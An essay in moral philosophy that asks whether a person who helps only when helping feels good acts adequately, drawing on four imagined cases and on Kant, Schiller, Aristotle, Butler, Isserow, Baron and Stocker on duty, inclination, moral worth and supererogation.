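# Doing good only when it feels good: duty, inspiration and going beyond duty

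## What the question asks

Moral philosophers have long distinguished two reasons why one person helps another. She may help because she thinks she must, which philosophers call the motive of *duty*. Any desire or feeling that moves her apart from that thought is an *inclination*, such as sympathy, affection, a good mood or admiration for somebody else's generosity. Most people act on a mixture of the two.

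Some people do good almost only when they feel like it. They give when a cause moves them and volunteer when they enjoy the work. Few would call them bad, and they often do a lot of good. But they also leave a lot undone, and it is not obvious what, if anything, is wrong with living like this.

A *feeling-dependent helper* is a person who helps when, and only when, helping feels good. Hardly anybody fits this description exactly, but it isolates the feature in dispute. She has no other fault, so any criticism of her conduct has to be about the way her help depends on her feelings.

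### Four cases

Helping can feel good or bad, and it can cost a lot or a little. The *cost* of an act is how much worse off it leaves the person who does it than another available act would have. Costly acts are often unpleasant, but not always. Ten minutes of helping in a filthy stairwell costs almost nothing, and a ruinous gift can be a joy to make. Suppose that all four combinations come up in one week.

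| Case | Cost | Feeling | The situation | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Pleasant | A cheerful neighbour on crutches asks her to carry his shopping upstairs, and they chat on the way. | Helps |
| B | Low | Unpleasant | A drunk man has collapsed in an empty street. He smells and swears at her. She would have to call an ambulance and wait ten minutes with him. | Walks on |
| C | High | Uplifting | A doctor's talk about a children's clinic leaves her elated. She could give the clinic three months' pay. | Gives |
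| D | High | Unpleasant | A bad-tempered former colleague is dying and has no family. He needs somebody to nurse him every evening for months. | Declines |

Almost everyone would say she did wrong in case B, because the man might have died and ten minutes of her time would have prevented it. In case C nobody could have complained if she had kept her money. So within a few days she has both fallen short of her duty and gone well beyond it.

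She gave up far more for the clinic than the man in the street needed from her, and even counting the elation she is worse off for the year. So the usual complaint about people who help when they feel like it, that they will not make sacrifices, does not apply to her. Case D is harder to judge. If she had promised to nurse the man, or if he were her father, many people would say she had to. As things stand, her refusal is wrong only if duty requires people to bear costs of that size for someone with no special claim on them.

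She may walk past the drunk man without thinking it is fine to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, people ordinarily feel some pull towards what they judge right, and the pull shifts when the judgement does. Someone who decides that a stranger's need matters more than her promise will ordinarily lose the motive to keep the promise and gain a motive to help the stranger. This leaves open how strong the pull is. The feeling-dependent helper may well feel it in case B, but it never determines what she does, because she follows her feelings even when they conflict with her judgement.

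### Required, optional, forbidden, supererogatory

An act is *required* if it would be wrong not to do it. A required act is also called a "duty" or an "obligation". An act is *forbidden* if it would be wrong to do it. Everything else is *optional*. Calling the ambulance is required, robbing the man is forbidden, and having tea instead of coffee is optional.

Some optional acts, however, are morally better than others. Choosing tea over coffee makes no moral difference, but giving the clinic three months' pay is morally better than giving it a small sum, even if the small sum would have satisfied duty. An act is *supererogatory* if it is morally better than the least that duty allows, yet not required. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Supererogation* (2002), David Heyd traces the modern secular debate to 1958, when the philosopher J. O. Urmson objected that the old threefold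 division had no proper place for acts such as a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save others.

Later writers tried to define this extra class by pairing a verdict on doing the act with a verdict on not doing it, and Heyd reviews these definitions. "Good to do, but not bad not to do" fails because not doing the act can have bad results. If she keeps her money, some children go untreated, although she has done no wrong. "Praiseworthy to do, but not blameworthy not to do" comes closer, but praise is directed at people, and we praise people for doing their plain duty when it takes courage. We also give no special praise for easy favours that nobody had to do. It is therefore safer to define the supererogatory by comparing acts, and to treat the credit the doer deserves as a separate question. Some philosophers, including Heyd, also require that the doer intend to benefit someone. On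 that stricter view, the gift in case C qualifies only if she gave it for the children's sake.

Some philosophers believe in a mirror image of the supererogatory, the *suberogatory*, which covers acts that are bad to do but not forbidden. A defender of the feeling-dependent helper might say that walking past the drunk man is such an act, mean but permitted. But the convincing examples of suberogatory acts are trivial, whereas leaving a man to die when ten minutes of help would save him is grave. Heyd mentions people who linger at a restaurant table while others wait for it, and he doubts that anyone can find a grave example, because a large part of morality's purpose is to forbid what is plainly bad.

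The word "supererogation" comes from the parable of the Good Samaritan. In the Latin text of *Luke 10:33–37*, the Samaritan is *misericordia motus*, moved by pity. He takes a wounded stranger to an inn, pays the innkeeper two denarii and promises to repay *quodcumque supererogaveris*, translated in the World English Bible's *Gospel according to Luke* as "Whatever you spend beyond that". Catholic theologians based their doctrine of optional good works on the distinction between commandments and counsels. Thomas Aquinas explained in the *Summa Theologica* article *Whether certain definite counsels are fittingly proposed in the New Law?* that a commandment is binding, while a counsel leaves the choice to the person who receives it. The great counsels are poverty, chastity and obedience, but anyone who gives alms without being obliged to follows a counsel on that occasion. The Church also taught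 that Christ and the saints had earned more merit than their own salvation needed, and that the pope could use the surplus to remit the penalties for other people's sins.

Martin Luther rejected the distinction in *Temporal Authority* (1523). He accused the university theologians of turning Christ's commands, such as the command to love one's enemies, into advice for the perfect, when Christ had meant them for everyone. In the Smalcald Articles he ridiculed monks, including his younger self, who thought they had good works to spare and could sell them. In his view nobody fulfils God's law, so nobody has a surplus. If Luther is right, the gift in case C does not go beyond duty. But he did not conclude that people should do good grudgingly, and in *Temporal Authority* he compared true Christians to an apple tree, which bears apples without needing a book of statutes.

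### Feeling good as aim, by-product and condition

People often say that someone like the feeling-dependent helper is "really doing it for herself". This charge confuses three relations between helping and pleasure.

Pleasure may be her aim. She carries the shopping in order to feel good, and the neighbour's relief is just the means. In *Unto Others* (1998), as Brunero explains, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson call a desire *instrumental* if it is for something solely as a means to something else, and *ultimate* otherwise. Pleasure may instead be a by-product. She wants the neighbour to get his shopping upstairs, and is pleased when he does. Or pleasure may be a condition. She helps only if helping will feel good, whatever her aim is.

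Someone who helps only when it feels good need not be helping for the sake of the feeling. Similarly, a man who swims in the sea only when the water is warm may be training for a race and dislike the cold. The definition of the feeling-dependent helper specifies when she helps but not her aim, so it can fit both someone who wants the elation and someone who wants the children treated but cannot get herself to act until she feels elated.

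These two women would behave identically in all four cases. If the clinic turned out to be a fraud, the woman who wanted elation would still have had it, as long as nobody told her, but the woman who wanted the children treated would not have got what she wanted, and she would wish to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on altruism uses the word to mean helping another person for that person's sake, and in that sense only the second woman is an altruist. In the looser sense of behaviour that benefits others, which covers even a mother bear defending her cubs, the motive makes no difference.

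Psychological egoists doubt that the second woman exists. They hold that all ultimate desires are directed at oneself, so anyone who enjoys helping must ultimately be helping for the enjoyment. The classic reply comes from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. Butler separates self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular affections such as hunger, ambition, revenge and love of one's neighbour, which aim at external things. We enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone only because we already have an appetite for food and none for stones. Pleasure in getting a thing thus presupposes a desire for the thing, and a person who wanted only her own pleasure would have nothing to take pleasure in. Love of one's neighbour is a desire of this kind, and the pleasure of helping depends on it.

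Butler grants the objection that the affection and the pleasure are still the helper's own. But he answers that by this standard every act comes from self-love, even that of a man who ruins himself to take revenge or to save a friend. Those acts would still differ from a cool calculation of one's own advantage, and we would need new words for the difference.

Butler's argument proves less than he hoped. Sober (1992) objects that its premises concern what people want, while hedonism, the version of egoism on which pleasure is the only ultimate goal, concerns why they want it. Nobody is pleased to receive banknotes without first wanting them, yet people want banknotes for what they buy. Similarly, a desire for the neighbour's relief could come before the pleasure of relieving him and still rest on a deeper desire for pleasure. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, rejects two ways of answering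 this objection, but argues that Butler's argument still blocks a popular inference to the conclusion that we intrinsically desire only pleasure. For example, a woman's pleasure after doing a kindness does not show that she did it for the pleasure.

A second gap is that even if her pleasure in case A proves that she wanted something beyond pleasure, it does not prove that she wanted the neighbour's good. She may have enjoyed being thanked, and Butler counts the esteem of other people as an external object too. Finding out which she wanted takes evidence about her, not just reflection on the nature of pleasure.

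Even if Butler is right that she cares about the people she helps, she still helps only when it feels good. In case B, the man's smell is enough to end whatever concern she has for him. So the charge of secret selfishness, which gets most of the attention, may be false without her conduct being any more acceptable. Other people can still count on her only when helping them happens to be agreeable, which is a different complaint.

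### Four senses of "adequate"

When one person says "at least she gives" and another answers "only when she is in the mood", they may be judging her by different standards, in which case they may not disagree. Each judgment needs a different kind of support.

The simplest standard is whether she meets her duty, which depends on what she does and omits, whatever her motives. If she is required to stop for the man, one case like B is enough to show that she fails this standard. The relevant evidence is imagined cases and the analysis of reasons, because an experiment can measure how many passers-by stop for a man on the pavement but not whether they are required to.

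A person can also do the right thing and earn no credit for it. *Moral worth* is the credit an act earns its doer because of the motive behind it, so the relevant acts here are the ones she performs, A and C. Heyd separates the merit an act has because it goes beyond duty from praise for the way a person met a moral challenge, so the gift to the clinic could have great merit while she deserves little praise for it. Imagined cases are especially useful here because they can keep the act the same and change only the motive, as Immanuel Kant did with a philanthropist who goes on helping after he has lost all sympathy. But they can't show which motives real people have, so we also need helpers' reports about themselves and experiments that check those reports.

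Being a good person is a matter of character, which includes what she would have done if the drunk man had been charming or the doctor's talk dull. It also comes in degrees. Heyd holds that virtue is open-ended and always leaves room for improvement, whereas duties have fairly definite conditions of fulfilment, so a person can fall short of an ideal without doing wrong. Testimony from unusually generous people is most relevant to what makes a good person, because they describe how they see their own choices. It is a poor guide to what duty requires. Many people who have done something heroic say that they only did what they had to, but Heyd observes that they would probably not expect the same of everyone else in their position.

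The last standard is whether enough good gets done. The children at the clinic are no worse off because their benefactor gave while feeling inspired, and three months' pay may do more for other people than years of small dutiful acts. Experiments matter a great deal here, because they can test whether good feelings lead people to help more, and for how long. Argument has to settle how much is enough, but even without an answer we can compare how much good the benefactor does now with how much she would do if she acted from duty instead. She might then stop for the drunk man but give the clinic nothing.

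## Kant's cases of helping from duty and from sympathy

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant gave the classic argument that a kind act can lack moral worth. He starts by claiming that only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence, courage and self-control are usually good to have, but they can make a villain more dangerous. A good will keeps its full worth even if bad luck stops it from achieving anything. To find out what such a will consists of, Kant looks at people who do what duty requires and asks what motivates them.

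### The shopkeeper and the friend of humanity

Kant begins with a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child pays no more than an adult. The shopkeeper treats his customers honestly, but he need not care about honesty, because a fixed price is good for business. Kant does not suppose that he treats them alike out of love either. He acts from self-interest, and hardly anyone would give him moral credit for it.

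People who directly want to do what duty requires are harder to judge. Kant thinks we have a duty to stay alive, for example, but most people look after their lives because they want to live, and he sees no moral content in that. He does see moral content when a man whose grief makes him long for death keeps himself alive because he thinks it is his duty.

Kant also holds that we have a duty to help others where we can, and he describes people who enjoy doing so without any vain or selfish purpose. They like spreading joy, and they delight in other people's contentment "insofar as it is their own work". Kant calls such help amiable and thinks it deserves praise and encouragement, but he denies that it has true moral worth. He compares sympathy with the love of honour, which sometimes happens to lead a person to do something useful. Butler's defence of the affections does not answer this,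 because Kant does not suspect these people of being secretly selfish.

Kant then supposes that the man's own grief destroys his sympathy. He still has the means to help, but he is too absorbed in his own troubles to be moved by other people's. If he now tears himself out of this "deadly insensibility" and helps solely because it is his duty, his act has genuine moral worth for the first time. If the helper who depends on feeling lost her sympathy in this way, she would stop helping.

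Finally, Kant imagines an honest man who is cold by temperament. He bears his own suffering patiently and perhaps expects other people to do the same. But he can give himself a far higher worth by helping from duty than a kind temperament could give him.

Kant's happy philanthropist helps from sympathy without any thought of duty, and his grieving one helps from duty without any sympathy, so the two cases differ in both motives. Kant does not describe somebody who enjoys helping and also thinks he must, and much of the later dispute is about such a person.

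### The argument from luck

Kant withholds credit because he thinks that feeling agrees with duty only by luck. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. An act has moral worth only if it is no accident that the person did the right thing.
2. An inclination is a desire for something other than doing right, such as a neighbour's relief or one's own pleasure. Whether acting on it is also right depends on the circumstances.
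3. So a person who does right from inclination alone does so by accident, and her act has no moral worth.

In the preface to the *Groundwork*, Kant says that without the right motive an act's agreement with the moral law is "contingent and precarious", because other motives sometimes produce lawful acts but more often unlawful ones. In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), he writes that when a person needs ambition, self-love or even a kindly instinct such as sympathy to make him do his duty, it is "merely accidental" that he does it, since the same motive could equally well lead him to violate it. For example, pity for a friend on trial can move a witness to lie.

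The feeling-dependent helper's week fits this argument well. The same disposition led her to carry the neighbour's shopping upstairs and to walk past the drunk man, who needed help far more. She helped in case A only because the neighbour was good company, so Kant would say her action had no moral worth, even though nothing went wrong.

She is also easier to criticise than Kant's friend of humanity. Sympathy can be painful, and a sympathetic passer-by might call an ambulance out of pity despite hating the wait. Someone who helps only when it feels good would not make that call.

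Luck also matters earlier, because nobody chooses to be born kind. Beiser (2005) explains in *Dispute with Kant* that Kant put natural kindness on a level with selfish desires because both are gifts of nature and take no effort of will. The cold man illustrates this, since he has to make an effort to give help that comes naturally to other people. A critic might answer that a strong sense of duty is also a gift, perhaps of a good upbringing. Kant's view in *Religion* is that the capacity to respect the moral law belongs to human nature, while each person has to acquire good character. The argument depends on this premise, which the example of a cold man who helps does not prove.

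### Duty in the background

If people deserve moral credit only when they act from the thought of duty, a woman who helps a friend out of affection deserves none. Her act would not obviously be better if she thought about duty first. In Bernard Williams's example, a man who saves his drowning wife only after deciding that morality permits it has had "one thought too many".

Isserow (2022), in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, reviews attempts to solve these problems while keeping duty necessary for moral worth. Richard Henson proposed that a person who helps from both sympathy and duty earns credit if duty alone would have been enough. Barbara Herman objected that this leaves too much to luck, because the same two motives could produce a wrong act when sympathy conflicted with duty. On her account, a person may feel sympathy and still act solely from duty if sympathy is not her reason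 for acting. Herman relies on Kant's view that an inclination moves a person only if she adopts it into her *maxim*, the general rule on which she acts. Isserow replies that this lets a good person have warm feelings but not act on them, whereas the critics wanted her to be able to act on them.

Herman and Marcia Baron describe another way for duty to operate. A *primary motive* is the consideration that moves a person to act, and that she would mention if asked why she did it. A *secondary motive* stays in the background and limits which of her other motives she will act on. Suppose that Beth helps her friend John move house because he needs help and she is fond of him. She has medical training, and if a disaster had struck that day, she would have gone to help the injured instead. She need not think about duty while she carries the boxes. Her concern for duty consists in what she would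 do if it conflicted with her affection.

A standing concern of this kind would make a difference in case B. Richard Brandt described conscience as a "back-up system" for when spontaneous caring fails to make us do what we should. In case A, a woman with such a system gladly carries the neighbour's shopping, and nobody could tell her apart from the feeling-dependent helper. In case B, she feels only disgust for the drunk man but calls the ambulance anyway. Unlike Kant's philanthropist, she has both motives, and her enjoyment does not count against her.

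Neither Herman nor Baron uses this background concern to decide whether a single act earns credit. Herman reserves moral worth for acts that duty directly motivates, and Baron is more interested in how a person conducts her whole life. Philip Stratton-Lake and Paul Benson each included a secondary motive in an account of the worth of particular acts, and Isserow mainly attacks these accounts.

### Isserow's doubts

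Suppose first that the secondary motive is a filter, so that a person acts on affection only if she judges the act to be right or permissible. Isserow does not object to Beth's having such a filter, because affection can blind people to other claims on them, but she does object to requiring one. Many parents make great sacrifices for a child without checking whether these are permissible, and some would have made them even if doing so had been wrong. Small children who do something kind may not yet be able to govern themselves by duty. Most people would give both the parents and the children some credit.

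The secondary motive might instead resemble a bodyguard who sleeps until a wire tied to his toe wakes him. Beth then acts from affection without thinking of duty, unless something in the situation warns her that she is about to do wrong. Isserow thinks that a sleeping bodyguard has no bearing on the credit for what Beth actually does. She compares him to Don, who deserves no share of the credit for a joint university project after leaving Beth to do it alone, even though he assures her that he would have stepped in if she had fallen ill. The comparison is imperfect because Don is a different person, while the readiness to leave for a disaster is Beth's own and may be part of why she can safely help a friend without checking. Baron can add that a commitment to duty also has other effects, such as prompting people to reflect on how they live. Isserow grants that Baron's version is less exposed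 to this objection.

Benson also requires a commitment strong enough to overcome temptation in other situations. Isserow imagines a thoroughly selfish man, Don, who hears a child crying in a house about to collapse. Don tells himself that it is not his child and that he is no firefighter, but he finds himself thinking that he simply must help, and he goes in. Benson has to deny him credit because his commitment to morality is so weak, which Isserow finds hard to believe. A Kantian could reply that Don's "must" is the thought of duty. That reply might work for Kant's view but not for Benson's, because one such thought is not a lasting commitment. The problem also arises for people who are not like Don. A woman who holds a stranger's baby while its mother boards a train might have refused if she had been wearing an expensive blouse. As Julia Markovits observes, we all have our breaking points,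 and if they counted against everything we did, almost no act would have moral worth.

Isserow therefore needs a different account of what makes a right act accidental. On her account, a right act is accidental when its motive has nothing to do with what makes it right. The shopkeeper's honesty is accidental because the motive is profit, and profit is not what makes a fair price fair. A person who helps because somebody needs help responds to what makes helping right, so her success is an achievement, even if she would have failed in other circumstances. Isserow compares her to a painter whose beautiful portrait is an achievement even though the painter would have chosen the wrong colours on a cloudy day.

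On this account, the credit in case A depends on the woman's aim. If she carried the shopping because the neighbour could not manage it, she earns credit, even though she would have let a ruder man struggle. If she did it to feel good, she earns none, like the shopkeeper. Kant would refuse her credit either way, unless the thought of duty moved her. So Kant and this account disagree about whether putting a condition on her help can take away the credit for helping when that condition was met.

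Isserow (2020), in *Moral Worth*, had already tried to combine what is right in both views. She proposed that an act has moral worth if the person is moved either by the thought that it is right or by the considerations that make it right, and that neither motive is worthier as such.

The case for feeling rests partly on Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing he ought to turn Jim in. Critics of Kant such as Nomy Arpaly think Huck deserves credit for his compassion. Isserow invents a counterpart, Schmuck Finn, who has read and accepts the arguments against slavery but cannot get rid of his contempt for people of other races. Schmuck lets Jim go only because he thinks it is right. Isserow gives Schmuck credit too, because he questions his hateful feelings and refuses to act on them. Schmuck resembles Kant's cold man, except that he has worse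 feelings to overcome.

Henson suggested that moral worth may be like a medal for winning a hard battle, which would explain why Kant prefers the grieving philanthropist to the happy one. Isserow agrees that such victories deserve credit but points out that sympathetic people win them too, for example when their wish to help a charity outweighs their wish to spend the money on themselves. She also denies that two good motives are always better than one. She thinks a friend who immediately lends you the airfare for a vital job interview is more admirable than one who also stops to consider whether the loan is morally appropriate. And if Schmuck had warmer feelings, he would lose the struggle we admire him for. Isserow is judging his act, not his character, which makes it less odd to say that he would be no better for losing his contempt.

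Acting from duty does not remove luck either, since a conscientious person can be wrong about what duty requires. Isserow thinks this is not a special problem for duty, because sympathy can also mislead people, as when a father lets his frightened daughter skip a vaccination. She conceded in 2020 that she had not answered every Kantian worry about luck. Her account does not vindicate the feeling-dependent helper in case B, who was moved neither by the man's need nor by the thought of duty.

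### Schiller's joke and his complaint

The suspicion that Kant had something against pleasure goes back to his own lifetime. The poet Friedrich Schiller wrote a short comic exchange in which a man confesses that he enjoys helping his friends and so doubts that he is virtuous. Another speaker advises him to learn to despise them and then do with disgust what duty commands.

Many philosophers have read this as Schiller's objection to Kant, but Beiser argues that it mocks a common misunderstanding of Kant. The lines come from the *Xenien*, a series of witticisms. In a letter of December 1793, Schiller said he was a Kantian on the chief points of morals. He accepted that an act is moral only if respect for the law determines it, no matter how refined the inclinations that might otherwise have led to it.

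Schiller treated the subject seriously in an essay of the same year, *On Grace and Dignity*. As Beiser recounts, he complains that Kant contrasts duty and inclination so sharply that he seems to preach "a dark and monkish asceticism". Schiller blames the presentation, not the doctrine. In his view, Kant was writing for an age that confused morality with happiness and needed a shock, so he became its Draco, after the Athenian lawgiver famous for harsh penalties. Schiller also understood why Kant set duty against feeling in his examples. If a man helps although he has no wish to, we can be sure that he isn't acting from inclination.

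Schiller himself was concerned with whether the person is virtuous. He would not call someone virtuous who always did his duty for the right reason but did it grudgingly. He defined virtue as "an inclination to duty", and thought poorly of a man who trusts his feelings so little that he has to check them against the moral law every time. Beiser takes this inclination to concern how someone acts, not why. Two people may both visit a sick friend because they ought to, one resentfully and the other happily. Schiller means an inclination formed by moral education, so the happy visitor is not simply lucky in his temperament.

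Interpreters differ on what the resentful visitor lacks. Beiser thinks he falls short in moral character. *Schiller and Kant on Grace and Beauty* treats the harmony of duty and inclination as an aesthetic requirement, so the visitor's conduct lacks beauty. On both readings, duty comes first when it conflicts with inclination, so Schiller does not support the feeling-dependent helper. She does her duty only when she happens to enjoy it, while Schiller's virtuous person has learned to enjoy doing it. Schiller also warned that love can deceive us into thinking we are acting unselfishly when we are acting from a deeper selfishness.

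### The cheerful heart and the sickroom

Kant replied in a long footnote to the second edition of *Religion*. According to Beiser, he praised the essay as masterly and thought he and Schiller agreed on the most important principles. But he refused to include grace in the concept of duty, because duty constrains us and grace is free of constraint.

Kant did, however, associate virtue with a courageous and cheerful state of mind. He took being happy in doing one's duty as a sign of genuine virtue, while doing it dejectedly suggested a slavish attitude and a hidden hatred of the moral law. This brings him closer to Aristotle, who thought that good people enjoy acting well. But cheerfulness does not prove virtue, since some people are cheerful by nature, and Schiller had already warned that graceful conduct never proves a moral motive.

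In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant distinguished pleasure that comes before any thought of the moral law, and can move us without it, from pleasure that comes only from having acted for the law's sake. The woman who calls the ambulance despite her disgust may feel the second kind afterwards, glad that she stopped. The feeling-dependent helper never feels it, because she helps only when she expects pleasure.

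The later book also contains a duty to cultivate sympathy, which seems to contradict the *Groundwork*. Kant had written there that love as a feeling "cannot be commanded", and that the Bible's command to love one's neighbour and one's enemies must therefore refer to helping them from duty. Nobody can feel sympathy on command, but people can decide where to go and whom to see. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, quote his instruction to seek out places where the poor lack basic necessities, and not to shun sickrooms or debtors' prisons in order to avoid painful feelings. We should neither let these feelings overwhelm us nor harden ourselves against them.

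Kant's reason for cultivating sympathy is that nature gave it to us to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish. As Baron and Fahmy point out, this is hard to reconcile with his insistence elsewhere that duty needs no help from other motives. Fahmy (2009) argues that sympathy is more than a reserve motive, and that we should also cultivate it because it allows us to respond to people with sensitivity and understanding. For example, a man who phones the ambulance purely from duty may still speak coldly to the drunk.

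Under this duty, the feeling-dependent helper should go where helping is likely to hurt, but she goes where it is pleasant. In case D, Kant would probably not require her to nurse her dying colleague every evening for months, because the duty to help leaves people a good deal of freedom over how much they do. But he does tell us not to stay away altogether to avoid seeing someone suffer. He was also wary of enjoyable generosity. He wrote that a rich man whose gifts require no sacrifice is "reveling in moral feelings" and should hardly count his giving as merit. The woman in case C did make a sacrifice, since she gave away three months' pay.

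### Where the fault lies

Neither Kant nor his critics treat pleasure in helping as a defect, but Kant condemns making duty depend on it. In *Religion*, he distinguishes frailty, in which a person accepts the moral law but gives in to a stronger inclination, from perversity, in which a person puts other motives ahead of the law. A woman who hurries past the drunk man and is ashamed of herself may only have been frail. The feeling-dependent helper does her duty only when she also feels like it, and Kant calls this order of priorities perverse. He adds that someone with these priorities may still act lawfully, so if everyone the helper met that week had been pleasant, nobody would have noticed anything wrong.

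Baron and Fahmy write that somebody who helps only when it is very easy cannot really be said to have adopted other people's happiness as a goal. The same seems true of somebody who helps only when she enjoys it, even if the help she enjoys giving sometimes requires great sacrifice. Case B involves a real fault on any of these views, including Isserow's.

It is less clear whether her habit also cancels the credit for case A. Kant expects the reader to agree that the happy philanthropist deserves no esteem, but many readers don't. Isserow thinks we should trust such familiar judgments, for example about our own parents' sacrifices, and revise the theory of luck to fit them, though she admits that they can be wrong. A Kantian can answer that we easily mistake our liking for kind people, and our gratitude to them, for esteem. More imagined philanthropists will not settle the matter, because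 the two sides would judge them differently too.

Isserow and Baron may also want the idea of moral worth for different purposes. Isserow wants to recognise the good acts of flawed people, partly because people become better through such acts. Baron wants to assess how a person lives. The help in case A can therefore count as a good act on Isserow's approach even if the life it belongs to falls short on Baron's.

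Kant acknowledged that people's motives are hard to discover, because we cannot observe other people's maxims, and sometimes not even our own. So his cases leave open whether people who expect a sense of duty to move them when their sympathy fails would actually stop for the drunk man.

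## Arguments that good people enjoy doing good

Kant took cheerfulness in doing one's duty as a sign of virtue, but he also thought that a man could earn the highest moral credit without enjoying what he did. Aristotle would have thought less of that man, because he believed that living well depends partly on what a person enjoys. The feeling-dependent helper might hope for Aristotle's support, since she enjoys all the good she does.

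### Pleasure as a sign of character

Aristotle writes in *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book I, that a man who does not rejoice in noble actions "is not even good". He argues that what people enjoy depends on what they love. Someone who loves horses takes pleasure in a horse, and someone who loves justice takes pleasure in just acts. So if a man repays a debt and feels only irritation at losing the money, he has done the just thing but does not love justice. Aristotle also says that nobody would call a man just if he did not enjoy acting justly, or generous if he did not enjoy giving. This is less convincing, because many people would call a judge just if she gave everyone a fair hearing, even if she found her work a burden.

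In Book 2 of the same work, Aristotle treats the pleasure or pain that accompanies an act as a sign of the person's character. In Book 7 he distinguishes two kinds of people who do not give in to bodily pleasure. The self-controlled person has bad desires but refuses to follow them, while the temperate person has no such desires. He also distinguishes two kinds who do give in. The person who lacks self-control knows that she is doing wrong, while the intemperate person thinks that she should pursue the pleasure.

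Aristotle is discussing bodily appetites, but his distinctions also apply to the drunk man in the street. A virtuous woman would call the ambulance and wait, without having to fight a wish to leave. A self-controlled woman would wait although she badly wanted to go home. A woman without self-control would walk on though she believed she ought to stop, and a woman with the corresponding vice would walk on untroubled. The feeling-dependent helper also walks on, so she ranks below the self-controlled woman, who helps him without enjoying it.

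Kant's cold man, who helps from duty, looks self-controlled in this sense. Aristotle would rank him below a man who gives gladly, because someone who has to force himself to give still partly wants to keep what he has. But Aristotle also says in Book 2 that what is good is better when it is harder, which seems to favour the cold man. One way to reconcile the two claims is to separate how hard a task is from how hard a particular person finds it, since a hard sonata stays hard even when a good pianist plays it with ease.

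Nomy Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, draws a related distinction, building on Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse. Kant's grieving philanthropist and his cold one both have to force themselves to help. The grieving man cares so much about other people that his concern moves him even in his misery, whereas the cold man has to force himself even on his best days, which suggests that his concern is half-hearted. Arpaly admits that Kant tells us too little about the cold man to be sure, since a person can seem cold, even to himself, for many reasons. Still, the distinction explains how a struggle to help can count in one man's favour and against another.

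### How practice changes what people enjoy

Aristotle remarks in Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a stone cannot be trained to rise, even if you throw it upwards ten thousand times. People can become virtuous because nature gives them the capacity for virtue and practice completes it. They become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre. Practice can also make people worse, just as playing the lyre badly produces bad players.

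Aristotle agrees with Plato that a good upbringing trains children's feelings as well as their conduct, so that they enjoy, and are pained by, the right things. For example, a boy may at first share his sweets only because his mother tells him to. If the training works, he comes to see why sharing is worthwhile, and then he likes doing it. Annas (2016), in *Virtue and Heroism*, a lecture defending a modern version of Aristotle's ethics, compares this to learning a practical skill. Beginners copy others and follow simple rules. Later they understand the reasons behind the rules, and can then act without the rules and even criticise what their teachers taught them.

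In this picture, the child's feelings come to agree with good judgement. The feeling-dependent helper reverses the order by waiting until she feels like helping. If Aristotle is right, she will never come to like the kinds of help she now dislikes, because she never practises them and instead gets into the habit of walking past people like the drunk man.

The good deeds of the woman in case A fall short too. Aristotle says in *Book 2* that a person may write a grammatical sentence by chance or by following somebody's instructions, without knowing grammar. Similarly, to act justly in the full sense, a person must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. When the woman carries her neighbour's shopping, she knows what she is doing, and if she wants him to have his groceries, she may also choose the act for its own sake. But her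 disposition is not firm, because it fails when the next person smells bad.

In *Book 7* Aristotle discusses Neoptolemus, a young warrior in Sophocles' play *Philoctetes*. Odysseus talks him into telling a lie, but he then abandons the plan because he takes pleasure in telling the truth. Aristotle does not blame him for acting for pleasure, because the pleasure was noble. A defender of the feeling-dependent helper could say that the helper also follows a noble pleasure when she gives money to the clinic. But Neoptolemus's pleasure led him away from a wrong act he had already agreed to. The helper's pleasure sometimes leads her to the right act, but in case B she acts wrongly because she doesn't feel it.

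The weakest part of Aristotle's theory is the claim that practice makes good acts enjoyable. He supports it by pointing to crafts, and to lawgivers who try to make citizens good by forming their habits. These examples make it plausible that practice changes people, but they don't show that it makes every good act enjoyable. Some people who nurse a difficult relative for years end up exhausted and no fonder of the work. It would be harsh to conclude that they were not good.

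### Courage and the boxer's blows

Aristotle himself makes an exception for courage. In *Book 3*, he compares a brave man to a boxer, who wants the pleasure of the crown and the honours but takes so many painful blows that the prize seems to contain no pleasure at all. Similarly, a brave man finds wounds and death painful, but faces them because it is noble to do so or shameful not to. Aristotle concludes that exercising a virtue is not always pleasant, except insofar as the person achieves its goal.

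He goes further and says that the better and happier a man is, the more the prospect of death will pain him, because his life is more worth living and he knows what he is losing. Soldiers with little else to live for may fight better, although they are less brave.

The brave man's pain does not make him merely self-controlled, because it comes from loving his life, which is not a bad desire. The same could be true of help that requires sacrifice. Suppose that a woman with a happy family agrees to nurse the dying colleague in case D. She will miss her children every evening, and her sadness is not a fault. If Aristotle's exception extends this far, good people need not enjoy every good act while they are doing it, but they must still care about its purpose and not resent the person they are helping.

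The brave man acts even though it hurts, which someone who helps only when it feels good would not do. His example therefore weakens the link between goodness and pleasure that she relies on.

### The hospital visit and the man who saves his wife

Two modern philosophers attacked the idea that duty is the best motive by looking at close relationships. Michael Stocker imagines that you are in hospital, bored and restless, when your friend Smith visits you again. He has come across town, and you thank him warmly. Smith says he is only doing his duty. You take this for politeness, but as you talk you realise he means it. He came because he thought he ought to, or because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more, and your friendship had little to do with it. Most people would feel the visit had lost much of its value.

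Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, uses such cases against theories that treat duty or the best outcome as what matters. He argues that a person should be able to value what moves her and be moved by what she values. A man who always acts on the reasons such theories give cannot be a friend, so if friendship is valuable, he must either have motives that don't match his values or live without friendship. Stocker makes the same complaint about a man who does everything for his own pleasure. He may enjoy a woman's company and do kind things for her, but he does not love her, because he does not do them for her sake.

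Smith's failure therefore does not justify helping only when it feels good. Someone who helps this way might be delightful company in the ward on a good day, but she would stay away once the visits became depressing, and a patient who needed her then might prefer Smith.

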